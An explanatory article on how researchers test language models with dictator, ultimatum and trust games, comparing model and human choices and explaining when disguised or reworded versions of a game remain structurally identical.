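# Disguised and structurally identical versions of fairness games given to language models

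## What are these games, and why might a model already know the answers?

The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the trust game are short laboratory experiments in which two people divide money under fixed rules. Economists use them to measure how much money people will give up to be fair or to punish unfairness, and how much they will risk by trusting a stranger. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published their ultimatum experiment in 1982, and Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published the trust game in 1995. Textbooks, lecture notes and research papers have described all three games and their results many times since.

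In the last few years, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many models split the money equally, and some turn down low offers. These choices are hard to interpret because developers train the models on huge collections of text that include the games and the usual findings. A model that gives away half may have worked out that choice from the situation in the prompt, or it may be repeating an answer from its training text.

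Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by rewriting the games. A textbook version uses the wording of the published experiments, with or without the game's name. A disguised version keeps the game's structure but changes the story and labels and leaves out the name. A changed-payoff version looks familiar, but its payoffs are altered so that the well-known choice is no longer advantageous. Results from the rewritten games mean little unless they are compared with results from the textbook version.

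### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives an amount of money (the pie) and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. With a pie of $100, a dictator might keep $60 and give $40, which ends the game. A dictator who cares only about her own payoff gives nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of the pie to a responder, who accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both players get nothing. For example, if the proposer offers $20 out of $100 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $80. A selfish responder would accept $20, or even $1, because either is more than nothing. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives the prediction for a pie of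 100 tokens as an offer of 1, which the responder accepts.

In the trust game, both players may start with some money, say $10 each. The sender passes any part of her $10 to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If he then returns $6, the sender ends with $11 and the receiver with $19, so both have gained. But a selfish receiver returns nothing, and a selfish sender who expects that sends nothing, so each keeps the original $10. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measure the receiver's behaviour by the return ratio, which is the amount returned divided by the amount received (6/15, or 0.4, in this example).

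### What people do

In all three games, people depart from the prediction that they will act selfishly. The averages below come from meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses these averages as the human reference points for testing models.

| Measure | Selfish prediction | Human average |
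|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: share of the pie given | 0 | 0.28 |
| Ultimatum game: share of the pie offered | smallest possible amount | 0.40 |
| Ultimatum game: share of offers rejected | 0 | 0.16 |
| Trust game: share of the endowment sent | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trust game: share of the available amount returned | 0 | 0.37 |

The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer is caution, since a dictator has no rejection to fear. The rejection rate of 0.16 covers all offers, including generous ones. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) notes that people reject offers below roughly 30% of the pie at high rates. In the trust game, a dollar sent returns about $1.11 on these averages, so the average sender gains a little but still risks losing the whole amount.

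Why would anyone reject $20 and leave with nothing? Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed an answer in 1999 that economists still use. They supposed that people have inequity aversion, a preference that gives up some payoff to reduce the gap between one's own payoff and another's. For two players the formula is

U = own payoff − α × (amount one is behind) − β × (amount one is ahead)

where U is how much the player values the outcome, α measures the dislike of having less than the other player and β the dislike of having more. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time.

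A responder with α = 0.5 who accepts $20 out of $100 ends up $60 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to her. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so she rejects. An offer of $40 would put her only $20 behind, so accepting is worth 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30, and she accepts. Her acceptance threshold, the smallest offer she accepts, is $25, because 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0.

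β determines how much a dictator who is ahead gives away. Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so she gives half the pie if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. The formula also rules out two behaviors, which helps in interpreting the model results later. Nobody rejects an equal split, however large α is, because there is no gap to dislike. Nobody with positive α and β gives away more than half, because that costs money and opens a new gap. Fehr and Schmidt further assumed that α is at least as large as β, meaning that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

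### How a model plays

A model usually plays these games without an opponent, and no real money is at stake for it. The researcher writes the rules into a prompt, asks for a decision and records the reply. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) prints its prompts in full. Each session begins with a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which reads "You are a helpful assistant." The user's side opens with "Hi, let's play a game." It then gives the rules, with a worked example in which one player keeps $60 and the other gets $40, and asks the question. The word "dictator" never appears in the dictator prompt, but the ultimatum prompt uses the roles Proposer and Responder, and anyone who has taken a course in the subject would recognize the game from those names.

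One reply is not enough because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It generates text piece by piece, and the software draws each piece at random using probabilities the model has computed. When a setting called temperature is near 0, the software almost always picks the most probable piece. At 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so less likely answers also appear. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, and study the distribution of the answers. Wang and colleagues collected 100 valid answers for every decision and left each model at its default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o. Each set of 100 answers comes from a single model, so it is not equivalent to answers from 100 participants.

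A person or a program then has to turn the reply into a number. Wang and colleagues told the models to put the amount in double square brackets, discarded replies that broke the format or refused, and continued until they had a hundred valid replies. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) let the models answer freely and then had each model convert its own reply into a fixed format. This keeps the reasoning visible, but a model may convert its answer incorrectly, and nobody else checks the conversion.

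These details can change the result. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts to choose from, answers shifted significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and decision. The rules and payoffs stayed the same, and the models lost only the option of choosing amounts between those listed. Any figure for how much a model gives therefore describes its answers to one prompt in one answer format.

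### What models do in the textbook versions

Studies from 2023 and 2024, several of which Teo tabulates, found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about as generous as people or more so. More recent studies cover many more models, but none newer than Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which are in Affonso's sample.

Einwiller and colleagues gave the dictator game to eight models from eight developers, using ten neutral wordings of the instruction and running each ten times at temperature 1.0, for up to 100 answers per setting. Most models centred on a 50/50 split, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from it. When models departed from an equal split, they tended to give more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the money. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, which kept the larger share more often than the others.

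Wang and colleagues used a different prompt and found the same typical amount given. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 of $100 every time, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B all gave significantly more than the human players in their comparison data. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, that were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. None came within 0.05 of the human dictator game average of 0.28, the margin he had set in advance.

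So the models are fairer than people in this game, if fairness means equality. Their answers also vary less. Wang and colleagues computed a standard deviation for each model, scaled to the range of possible answers and averaged over five decisions, two of which came from other games. It was 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.054 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.231 for people. Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.218, varied nearly as much as people did. The human average of 0.28 combines answers that differ from person to person, so a model that always answers $50 doesn't reproduce the average or the variation.

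Inequity aversion cannot explain why models give away most of the pie, whatever the values of α and β. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including training that favours fairness as a safe answer and a lack of self-interest. A lack of self-interest would matter because the selfish prediction assumes that the player wants the money, which a model never receives.

Ultimatum offers vary more. In Bin Tareaf's test, each model played both roles, usually in six runs of 50 one-shot games with a pie of 100 points. Seven of the twelve models offered on average between 0.47 and 0.51 of the pie. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 offered just 0.22, and R1-Distill, the only model in the set with special training in step-by-step reasoning, offered 0.20. Qwen2.5-7B offered 0.60. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average of 0.40.

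Responders differ even more. Wang and colleagues asked each model to name the smallest amount it would accept out of $100, and GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs. GPT-4o was stating a threshold, not responding to an actual offer, but its answer is about as close as possible to the selfish prediction. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also named lower amounts than people do, and only DeepSeek-V3 did not.

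Bin Tareaf instead put real offers to the responders, using a fixed offer schedule, a preset list that every responder sees, so that acceptance does not depend on what proposers happen to offer. The nine offers ran from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games for each. In the textbook version, Qwen3-8B accepted everything. The acceptance threshold was 25 for Qwen3-14B, 33 for two Qwen2.5 models, which is close to the point where people start to refuse, and 50 for Mistral-7B. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5-7B rejected essentially every offer, including equal splits. No degree of inequity aversion explains rejecting an equal split, and doing so earns the responder nothing. These two models may have failed to follow the rules, so rejection alone is weak evidence of a sense of fairness.

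There is less evidence on the trust game. Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, but they mainly studied what the models expected receivers to do. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They then generated five new exchanges from the model's prediction, asked again, and repeated this for 30 steps. After enough steps, the starting examples lose their influence and the predictions settle around what the model expected before it saw any examples. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, whose mean is 0.372, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected receivers to return less.

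Yan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1's expectations carry over into its play by having it act as the receiver. A model built on GPT-4.1's own expectations predicted its returns slightly better than one built on the human distribution, with a typical error of 0.119 against 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their prompt also had GPT-4.1 imagine that it was a behavioural economics researcher, and a researcher who had read the literature would expect about 0.37 too.

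Affonso compared developers by testing 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, all at temperature 1.0. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the total, while the newest OpenAI models offered less. In the trust games, he scored each model on an index from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.03, close to the selfish prediction, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. Company averages were 0.57 for Anthropic, 0.44 for Google, 0.41 for DeepSeek and 0.40 for OpenAI.

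Affonso concludes that the company behind a model explains more of the variation in trust and cooperation than its size or generation does. But the company averages are rough. OpenAI's 0.40 includes a model at 0.03, so some of its other models must score well above the average, and Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have only one model each in the sample. Most of the games ran for ten rounds with the full history visible, so a generous transfer may have been an attempt to influence the opponent's next move. The larger and more expensive models played only one trial in each condition, against programmed opponents. The spread from 0.03 to 0.66 is too wide for these weaknesses to explain, but the order of the companies in the middle could easily change.

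### Three accounts of a fair choice

Three accounts could explain why GPT-4o gives away $50 in all 100 runs. On the recall account, the model recognises the experiment and reproduces the published result. On the learned-norm account, it applies a general rule, such as "split equally", to any situation that looks like sharing, even if the experiment was not in its training data. On the outcome-preference account, its choices depend on who ends up with what, and change when those outcomes change. An equal split in the textbook version fits all three accounts, and repeating the same prompt only confirms that the answer is stable.

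GPT-4o gives half as a dictator, yet as a responder it would accept $1 while the proposer keeps $99. This is an odd pair of choices under the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Giving half requires β, the dislike of being ahead, to be at least 0.5. Accepting $1 requires 1 − α × 98 to be at least zero, so α, the dislike of being behind, can be at most about 0.01. This reverses the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

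But the oddity rules out only that one kind of preference. A player might value both players' payoffs and think each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. She would split $100 equally, and she would also accept an offer of $1, because rejecting it would leave both players with nothing. The learned-norm account can also explain both choices if it adds a second rule, that something is better than nothing.

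The recall account has its own difficulty because the literature contains two answers to every game, the selfish solution that theorists derive and the different behaviour that experimenters observe in people. Teo argues that models recall the theorists' answer. He describes human behaviour as the classical solution plus a correction for people's limited capacity to calculate, and holds that a model which has learned the worked solutions from text produces only the classical part. The $1 threshold fits this version well, but the dictator results fit it badly, because the classical dictator gives nothing and the models in Teo's own table split more fairly than people do. If recall can mean the theoretical answer in one role and an idealised experimental answer in another, it is consistent with nearly anything a model does in a textbook game.

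The models' explanations also do not show whether the models prefer fair outcomes. Affonso found that Anthropic's models mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other companies' models. A model might write that way because it prefers fair outcomes, because it is following a norm, or because it is drawing on articles about the ultimatum game, which mostly discuss these ideas.

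In the textbook games, Einwiller and colleagues replaced the short system message with the long ones that companies use in their own chatbots. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away more with the DeepSeek and Grok messages. The payoffs had not changed, so this counts against the simplest outcome-preference account of those two models, in which the preference is fixed. But a preference could depend on the character that a system message describes.

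Further progress requires games for which the accounts predict different answers, either because the story is unfamiliar or because the familiar answer now earns a lower payoff. Affonso registered tests with other cover stories but did not run them at scale. Bin Tareaf built both kinds of game, including an ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects the offer receives 40 points.

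## When do two different stories describe the same game?

A disguised version is informative only if the new story doesn't change the game. Suppose a model gives away half the pie in the textbook version and a fifth in a disguised version. The unfamiliar wording may have caused the drop, or the researcher may have accidentally changed the incentives, so that the model faced a different decision. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a definition of when two descriptions are of the same game.

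### The same choices and the same payoffs

The definition is simplest when both players choose at the same time. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors score less than two cooperators. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators get 5 points each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2.

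Now replace the players with two shops that each keep their prices or cut them. This is the same game if "keep" translates "cooperate", "cut" translates "defect", and every combination pays what it paid before. Two shops that keep their prices must earn 5 each, a shop that cuts alone must earn 10, and so on. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues write the condition as

u′ᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions in the original game, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ translate them into the new story. Player i's payoff is uᵢ in the original game and u′ᵢ in the new story. Each action needs exactly one translation, and the equation must hold for both players in every combination of actions. For the two shops, this means checking eight payoffs.

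One wrong payoff is enough to make the two stories describe different games. If a shop that cuts its prices alone earns 4 instead of 10, it does better by keeping its prices when the other shop keeps them, because it then earns 5. The story reads almost the same, but it is now a changed-payoff version.

The definition in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) also includes a translation for the players, so the first player in one story can be the second in another, as long as her options and payoffs move with her.

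### The order of moves and what each player knows

Players in the ultimatum and trust games take turns, which a table of actions and payoffs doesn't show. In an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, $50 and $20 out of $100, the responder has four possible plans: accept both offers, accept only $50, accept only $20, or reject both. A table can show what each player earns for every pairing of an offer with a plan, but the same table also fits a game in which the responder writes down her plan before she learns the offer.

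Deciding in advance which offers to accept is different from responding to an actual offer. A selfish responder who is sure that the offer will be $50 loses nothing by writing "accept only $50", because her refusal of $20 never takes effect. If she is actually offered $20, refusing it costs her $20.

For games played in turns, structural identity has to cover more than payoffs. *Quantum realization of extensive games* (2010) lists the standard components of such a game: the players, the possible sequences of moves, who moves at each point, any chance events, what each player knows when she moves, and the payoffs. Two games are isomorphic, or structurally identical, if they differ only in the labels on these components. *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (2020) formalizes this with one-to-one maps between the components of the two games, so that everything in each game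 has a counterpart in the other.

Under this fuller definition, Wang and colleagues and Bin Tareaf use different games, because Wang and colleagues ask the responder for the smallest amount it would accept, while Bin Tareaf gives it actual offers. If a disguised version shows the responder an offer, researchers should compare it with a textbook version that does the same.

In the trust game, the sender has to know that the experimenter will triple her money, and the receiver has to know how much she sent. If the sender in a story learns about the tripling only after the money has arrived, the story describes a different game. Every payoff is the same, but she thought she was making a gift because she didn't know the money was an investment.

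### Five kinds of change

Researchers can alter a textbook game in five ways. The table ranks them from the smallest departure to the largest.

| Change | Example in the ultimatum game | Is it still the same game? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the name | Delete "ultimatum game", "Proposer" and "Responder" | Yes |
| New labels | "Player A" becomes "Employee 47" | Yes |
| New story | Two workshops divide days of kiln time | Only if the story adds nothing that matters to the players |
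| Rescaled numbers | Both players' payoffs become ten times larger | Yes, apart from the size of the stakes |
| Changed payoffs | A responder who rejects receives 40 points | No |

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) separates the features of a prompt that affect payoffs from all the others. In the ultimatum game, the features that affect payoffs are the size of the pie, the possible offers, the roles, and the consequences of accepting and rejecting. Everything else can vary without changing the game, and Dong and colleagues used ChatGPT to write most of their dictator and ultimatum scenarios on that basis.

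Rescaling is a borderline case. A pie of 10,000 cents is the same as a pie of $100, but a pie of $1,000 changes the actual payoffs. Even so, multiplying both players' payoffs by the same factor does not change the choices of a player who follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula. A responder with α = 0.5 rejects any offer below a quarter of the pie, whether the pie is $100 or $1,000.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten should not affect selfish players, because their best choices stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this on five commercial models, and all five changed their rates of cooperation substantially from one scale to another. Even a change of units can therefore alter a model's answer, so researchers should not rescale a game and rewrite its story in the same step. If they do and the answer changes, they cannot tell which change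 was responsible.

### Disguising the ultimatum game

Consider a disguise that looks sound at first. Two pottery workshops can share a kiln for ten days. Workshop A proposes a schedule, and workshop B signs it or refuses. If B refuses, neither workshop gets the kiln. Each part of the ultimatum game has a counterpart:

| Ultimatum game | Kiln story |
|---|---|
| Pie of $100 | Ten days of kiln time |
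| Proposer | Workshop A |
| Responder | Workshop B |
| Offer | Number of days for B |
| Accept | Sign |
| Reject | Refuse |
| Both players get nothing | Neither workshop gets the kiln |

If workshop A offers three days and B signs, A has seven days and B has three, which corresponds to an offer of $30. A can offer any whole number of days from 0 to 10, and B can answer each offer in two ways, so there are 22 possible endings. These match the textbook version's endings only if its proposer is also limited to multiples of $10. Otherwise the textbook proposer could offer $45, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of days. This difference may matter, since Wang and colleagues' list of 21 amounts changed many answers.

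The stated payoffs match, but the story adds facts missing from the textbook version, such as need. A workshop with an urgent order could lose a customer if it gets no kiln time, so getting nothing may be worse for one side than for the other. A proposer who gives that workshop seven days might be responding to its need and may not be generous in general.

Ownership can also differ between the stories. The story leaves out who owns the kiln, so a reader may assume that the workshop drawing up the schedule does. Giving B two days would then be a favour, whereas $20 out of $100 that neither player earned looks like a poor offer. A story can instead give the responder a claim to a share. In the sample ultimatum scenarios from Dong and colleagues, the responder is a collaborator who took part in the work, so half the money could be payment for half the labour.

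Two potters who share a kiln will probably deal with each other again. Refusing a bad schedule now may get B a better one next month, so refusing makes sense even for a selfish workshop. A one-shot ultimatum game lacks this incentive because it has no later rounds.

A day may also be worth more to one player than to the other. Suppose a day of firing earns A $10 but earns B only $5. An equal split of five days each gives A $50 and B $25. Their earnings are closest when A takes three days and B takes seven, earning $30 and $35. A model playing A that proposes three days for itself could be generous or could be equalising income.

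There are smaller gaps too. A real workshop would answer a bad schedule with a counter-proposal, which the ultimatum game forbids. If the kiln goes to a third workshop after a refusal, B's decision helps someone outside the game. And a workshop may have employees, in which case the person who signs is also deciding for them. A repaired version closes these gaps:

> A school has a kiln that would otherwise stand idle for ten days, so it offers those days free to two workshops, A and B, each run by a different person. The two people are equally well off, have never met and will never deal with each other again. Each day of kiln time earns either workshop exactly $10. The school tossed a coin to choose who makes the proposal, and A won. A proposes how many whole days each workshop gets, and all ten days must be allocated. B sees the proposal and signs or refuses. There is no second proposal.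 If B signs, each workshop gets its days. If B refuses, the kiln stands idle and neither workshop earns anything. Both people know all of this.

Details added to make the story match the game, such as ten identical days, a coin toss and two strangers who will never meet again, make it read like an experiment, which partly defeats the purpose of a disguise. They could also influence the answer, since a model may read "will never deal with each other again" as a hint to be selfish. The remedy is to add equivalent sentences to the textbook version, so that both prompts contain the same hints.

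### Why game theory's usual equivalence is too loose

Game theorists widely use a more permissive definition of equivalent games than the one above. It allows multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant to them, which can depend on the other players' choices but not on her own. Neither change affects which of her choices earns her the most, so the Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no player gains by changing her own choice alone, also stay the same. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, in simultaneous games, these are the only transformations that convert each player's payoffs outcome by outcome and preserve the equilibria of every game.

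This works when players care only about their own payoffs. Fairness games exist because people also compare their payoffs with someone else's, and these changes do not preserve that comparison.

Suppose the responder in a $100 ultimatum game also receives $40 whether or not they accept the offer. A selfish responder still accepts an offer of $1, because $41 is more than $40, and a selfish proposer still offers as little as possible. But an offer of $50 now leaves the responder with $90 and the proposer with $50. The proposer has to offer $30 for both to finish with $70.

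The change also moves the acceptance threshold of a responder who dislikes inequality. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, her threshold falls from $25 in the textbook version to $10 after the $40 gift. If she accepts $10, she has $50 and the proposer has $90, an outcome worth 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 to her. If she rejects it, she has $40 and the proposer has nothing, which is also worth 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 30. Her preferences are the same in both games, but a researcher who treated the games as equivalent would conclude that she was inconsistent. Researchers deliberately use this difference in tests with unequal endowments.

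In Bin Tareaf's game, the responder receives 40 points only if she rejects, so even a selfish responder should change her behaviour and refuse any offer below 40. This makes it a different game under both the strict and the loose equivalence.

The loose equivalence can count very different versions of the dictator game as the same. The recipient makes no choice, so she has no best choice that a change in her payoffs could alter. A game in which the experimenter destroys whatever the dictator gives away would therefore count as equivalent to the original, although almost nobody would expect a dictator to treat the two alike.

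Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, distinguishes three grades of equivalence. The strict grade, which he traces to John Nash, requires the same payoffs after relabelling. Cardinal equivalence allows each player's payoffs to be multiplied by a positive factor and shifted by a constant, and these can differ between players. Ordinal equivalence preserves only each player's ranking of the outcomes. The strict grade is the safe one for fairness games. The Fehr–Schmidt formula would also make the same predictions if both players' payoffs were multiplied by the same positive factor or shifted by the same constant. But a player who thinks in proportions might find a $20 gap large when the payoffs are $40 and $60 and trivial when they are $1,040 and $1,060.

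### Measuring how much the story changes the choices

Once two versions pass the strict test, researchers can measure how far a model's answers move between them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a robustness score that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the story made no difference at all. The researcher asks for a decision many times under each story and records how often the model chooses each action. Call the two sets of frequencies p and q, and their average m. The score is

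R = 1 − D(p, q) / log 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are:

D(p, q) = ½ K(p, m) + ½ K(q, m)

K(p, m) = sum over actions a of p(a) × log( p(a) / m(a) )

K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals m and grows as p moves away from m. D is zero when the two stories produce identical frequencies and log 2 when the model never makes the same choice under both stories. With more than two stories, the score uses the pair that differs most, so adding a story can lower the score but never raise it.

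Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues analysed existing data from a 2024 experiment in which Lorè and Heydari gave four games to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2 under five stories, with 300 runs for each combination. Mousavi Davoudi's team used two of the stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends who want a compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of the 300 business runs and in 296 of the 300 friend runs (98.7%).

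In this case, the story almost completely reversed GPT-4's choice. The values for cooperating and defecting are 0 and 1 in p, 0.987 and 0.013 in q, and 0.493 and 0.507 in m. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 equals 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. K(p, m) is 0.981 and K(q, m) is 0.917, so D is 0.949 and the score is about 0.05.

The rates in this calculation are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts, as the article did not include the results of individual runs. The imprecision hardly matters for GPT-4, whose score would still be only about 0.15 if the true rate among friends were 95%. A bigger limitation is that all three models are from 2023 and the prisoner's dilemma is not about dividing money. The result shows that a story can reverse a model's choice, but it is weak evidence of how current models divide money.

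The score also comes from an extreme pair of stories. Other researchers summarise Lorè and Heydari's experiment as showing that GPT-4 reasoned mainly from the structure of the game. Both descriptions can be true, because the score compares two of the five stories, and one of those makes the other player a friend. Someone who cares about her friends could reasonably cooperate with them and defect against a rival firm, even at identical payoffs, because the relationship is different, as in the kiln example.

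A high score needs just as much care. The table gives the reconstructed share of runs in which each GPT model cooperated:

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.087 | 0.323 | 0.000 | 0.987 |
| Snowdrift | 0.130 | 0.340 | 0.000 | 0.990 |
| Stag hunt | 0.167 | 0.337 | 0.817 | 0.997 |
| Harmony | 0.190 | 0.433 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

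In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.93, far above GPT-4. But in the harmony game, where cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does, GPT-3.5 defected in 81% of the runs with the business story, losing points each time. Its choices changed little between stories partly because it played different games in much the same way. GPT-4 responded to the payoffs in the business story, never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperating in the harmony game.

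Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They propose a second measure, of how strongly a model's choices follow differences in payoff, but report no values for it. They also shrink all their published effects by 30% to be cautious, which gives average scores over the four games of 0.967 for GPT-3.5, 0.731 for LLaMa-2 and 0.651 for GPT-4. Without the shrinkage, the averages would be about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.50. GPT-3.5, which was the least sensitive to the game, scores highest in both cases.

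In fairness games, a model can give consistent answers without showing any concern for who gets what. If Qwen3-8B kept accepting every offer under every story, and Gemma-2 kept rejecting nearly all of them, both would score close to 1 for consistency. A stable answer is evidence of a preference only if the model also changes its answer when the payoffs change, so researchers need versions with changed payoffs as well as disguised ones.

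Another drawback is that the score treats amounts of money as unrelated categories, so a model that moves from always giving $50 to always giving $49 scores 0, the same as one that moves from $50 to nothing. Researchers should therefore also report how much the average amount changed.

### Thousands of stories around one game

Two stories are a small sample of the ways to describe a game. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) automated the writing of stories for a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other player 0. The stories varied in three ways. Each had one of ten topics, including business, sport and the global politics of three different centuries. The world was real or imaginary, and the two characters were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances.

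For each of the 60 combinations, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 stories in batches of ten. After each batch, it summarised each story in one line, and the next prompt included these summaries with an instruction to write something different. Robinson and Burden then presented each story in a fresh session to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked the model to choose A or B and justify its choice. They ran every story twice, swapping the letters the second time. Because the program can write new stories for every test, a model is unlikely to have seen them during training.

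Cooperation varied widely between stories. Llama cooperated in 26% of the stories about sporting events and 75% of those about twenty-first-century global politics. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%. On average, cooperation was almost the same in real and imaginary worlds, but this average combined large effects in opposite directions. In stories about fifth-century politics among allies, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one.

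Swapping the option letters leaves the game unchanged, yet it reversed the choice in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Most often, the models cooperated less when cooperation was option B. A study that always puts the fair choice first would probably overstate how often models choose it.

Much of the variation followed a pattern. A simple statistical model using only the topic, the world, the relationship and the order of the options predicted 70% to 74% of the choices. The language models sometimes wrote in their justifications that they were facing a prisoner's dilemma, but their choices varied just as much in those cases.

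Robinson and Burden's stories may not all describe the same game. They told the story-writing model not to state the payoffs, so that the tested models would not rely on a memorised answer. In their sample story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they achieve moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If only the Fund chooses flexible conditions, it gains a short-term advantage in influence. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the Fund values that advantage more than the shared success, which the story doesn't specify. A reader who assumes the opposite is considering a different game, in which even a selfish player does best to cooperate if the other player cooperates. Some of the variation between topics may therefore reflect real differences in incentives.

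Stating the payoffs solves that problem but can also change what models choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios about AI safety risks, added explicit payoffs to stories that had described the outcomes in words. Across 14 models, in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (another name for snowdrift), choices that fit a Nash equilibrium became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices that maximise the players' combined payoff became 10.6 points less common. When the researchers removed the story and gave only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the vast majority of the models chose to defect. A textbook version with dollar amounts and a disguised version without them therefore differ in both the story and how they present the payoffs. To isolate the effect of the story, both versions have to give the payoffs in numbers, with the same amount of detail.

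## Do people play the same game differently under a different story?

People who have never heard of the ultimatum game also change their choices when an experimenter rewords it. How much their choices change depends on the game and on what the new words imply. Researchers need this comparison to interpret the models' answers, because a model that gives less under a disguise may have failed to recall a memorised answer, or it may be responding to the new wording as people would.

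### Dividing, selling and claiming

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991; journal version 1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, compared two wordings of an ultimatum game over $10. In the first, the instructions said that each pair had provisionally been allocated $10, and person A proposed how to divide it. In the second, a seller chose a price and a buyer decided whether to buy. At a price of $8, a sale earned the seller $8 and the buyer $2, so choosing that price was equivalent to offering $2 in the first wording. If the buyer refused, both got nothing. The answer format also differed slightly, with sellers circling a price on a form and person A filling in the amounts.

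The researchers also varied how people got the first role. In some sessions they assigned it. In others, twelve participants took a ten-question quiz and were told in the instructions that the six highest scorers would have earned the right to move first. The quiz doesn't change the bargaining payoffs, but it changes more than the wording because it gives the proposer some claim to the better position.

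When the task was to divide $10 and the experimenters assigned the roles, more than 85% of proposers offered $4 or more. When the task was a sale and sellers had earned their role in a quiz, fewer than 45% did. Each change alone lowered offers significantly. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, was 0.03 for the sale wording and 0.04 for the quiz. Combining the two changes lowered offers further, but the further drop could easily be chance in samples this small (24 pairs played the sale version with assigned roles).

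A different story can also make people more generous. *The claiming effect* (Larrick and Blount, 1997) found more generosity when players claimed money from a shared pool than when they played an equivalent ultimatum game. Suppose the first player claims $80 from a pool of $100. The second player sees the claim and either takes the remaining $20 or claims more, in which case both get nothing. The $80 claim corresponds to an offer of $20, and overclaiming corresponds to rejecting it. The games no longer match exactly if the second player can also claim less than the remainder, although she gains nothing by doing so.

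The textbook wording is therefore one story among several, and people's offers in it are no more natural than their offers in a sale.

### A new name for the same game

Changing only a game's name can change how people play it. In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played it as the "Wall Street Game", a name that suggested competition, and half as the "Community Game", which suggested cooperation. The Israeli sessions were in Hebrew. Players cooperated more often under the community name.

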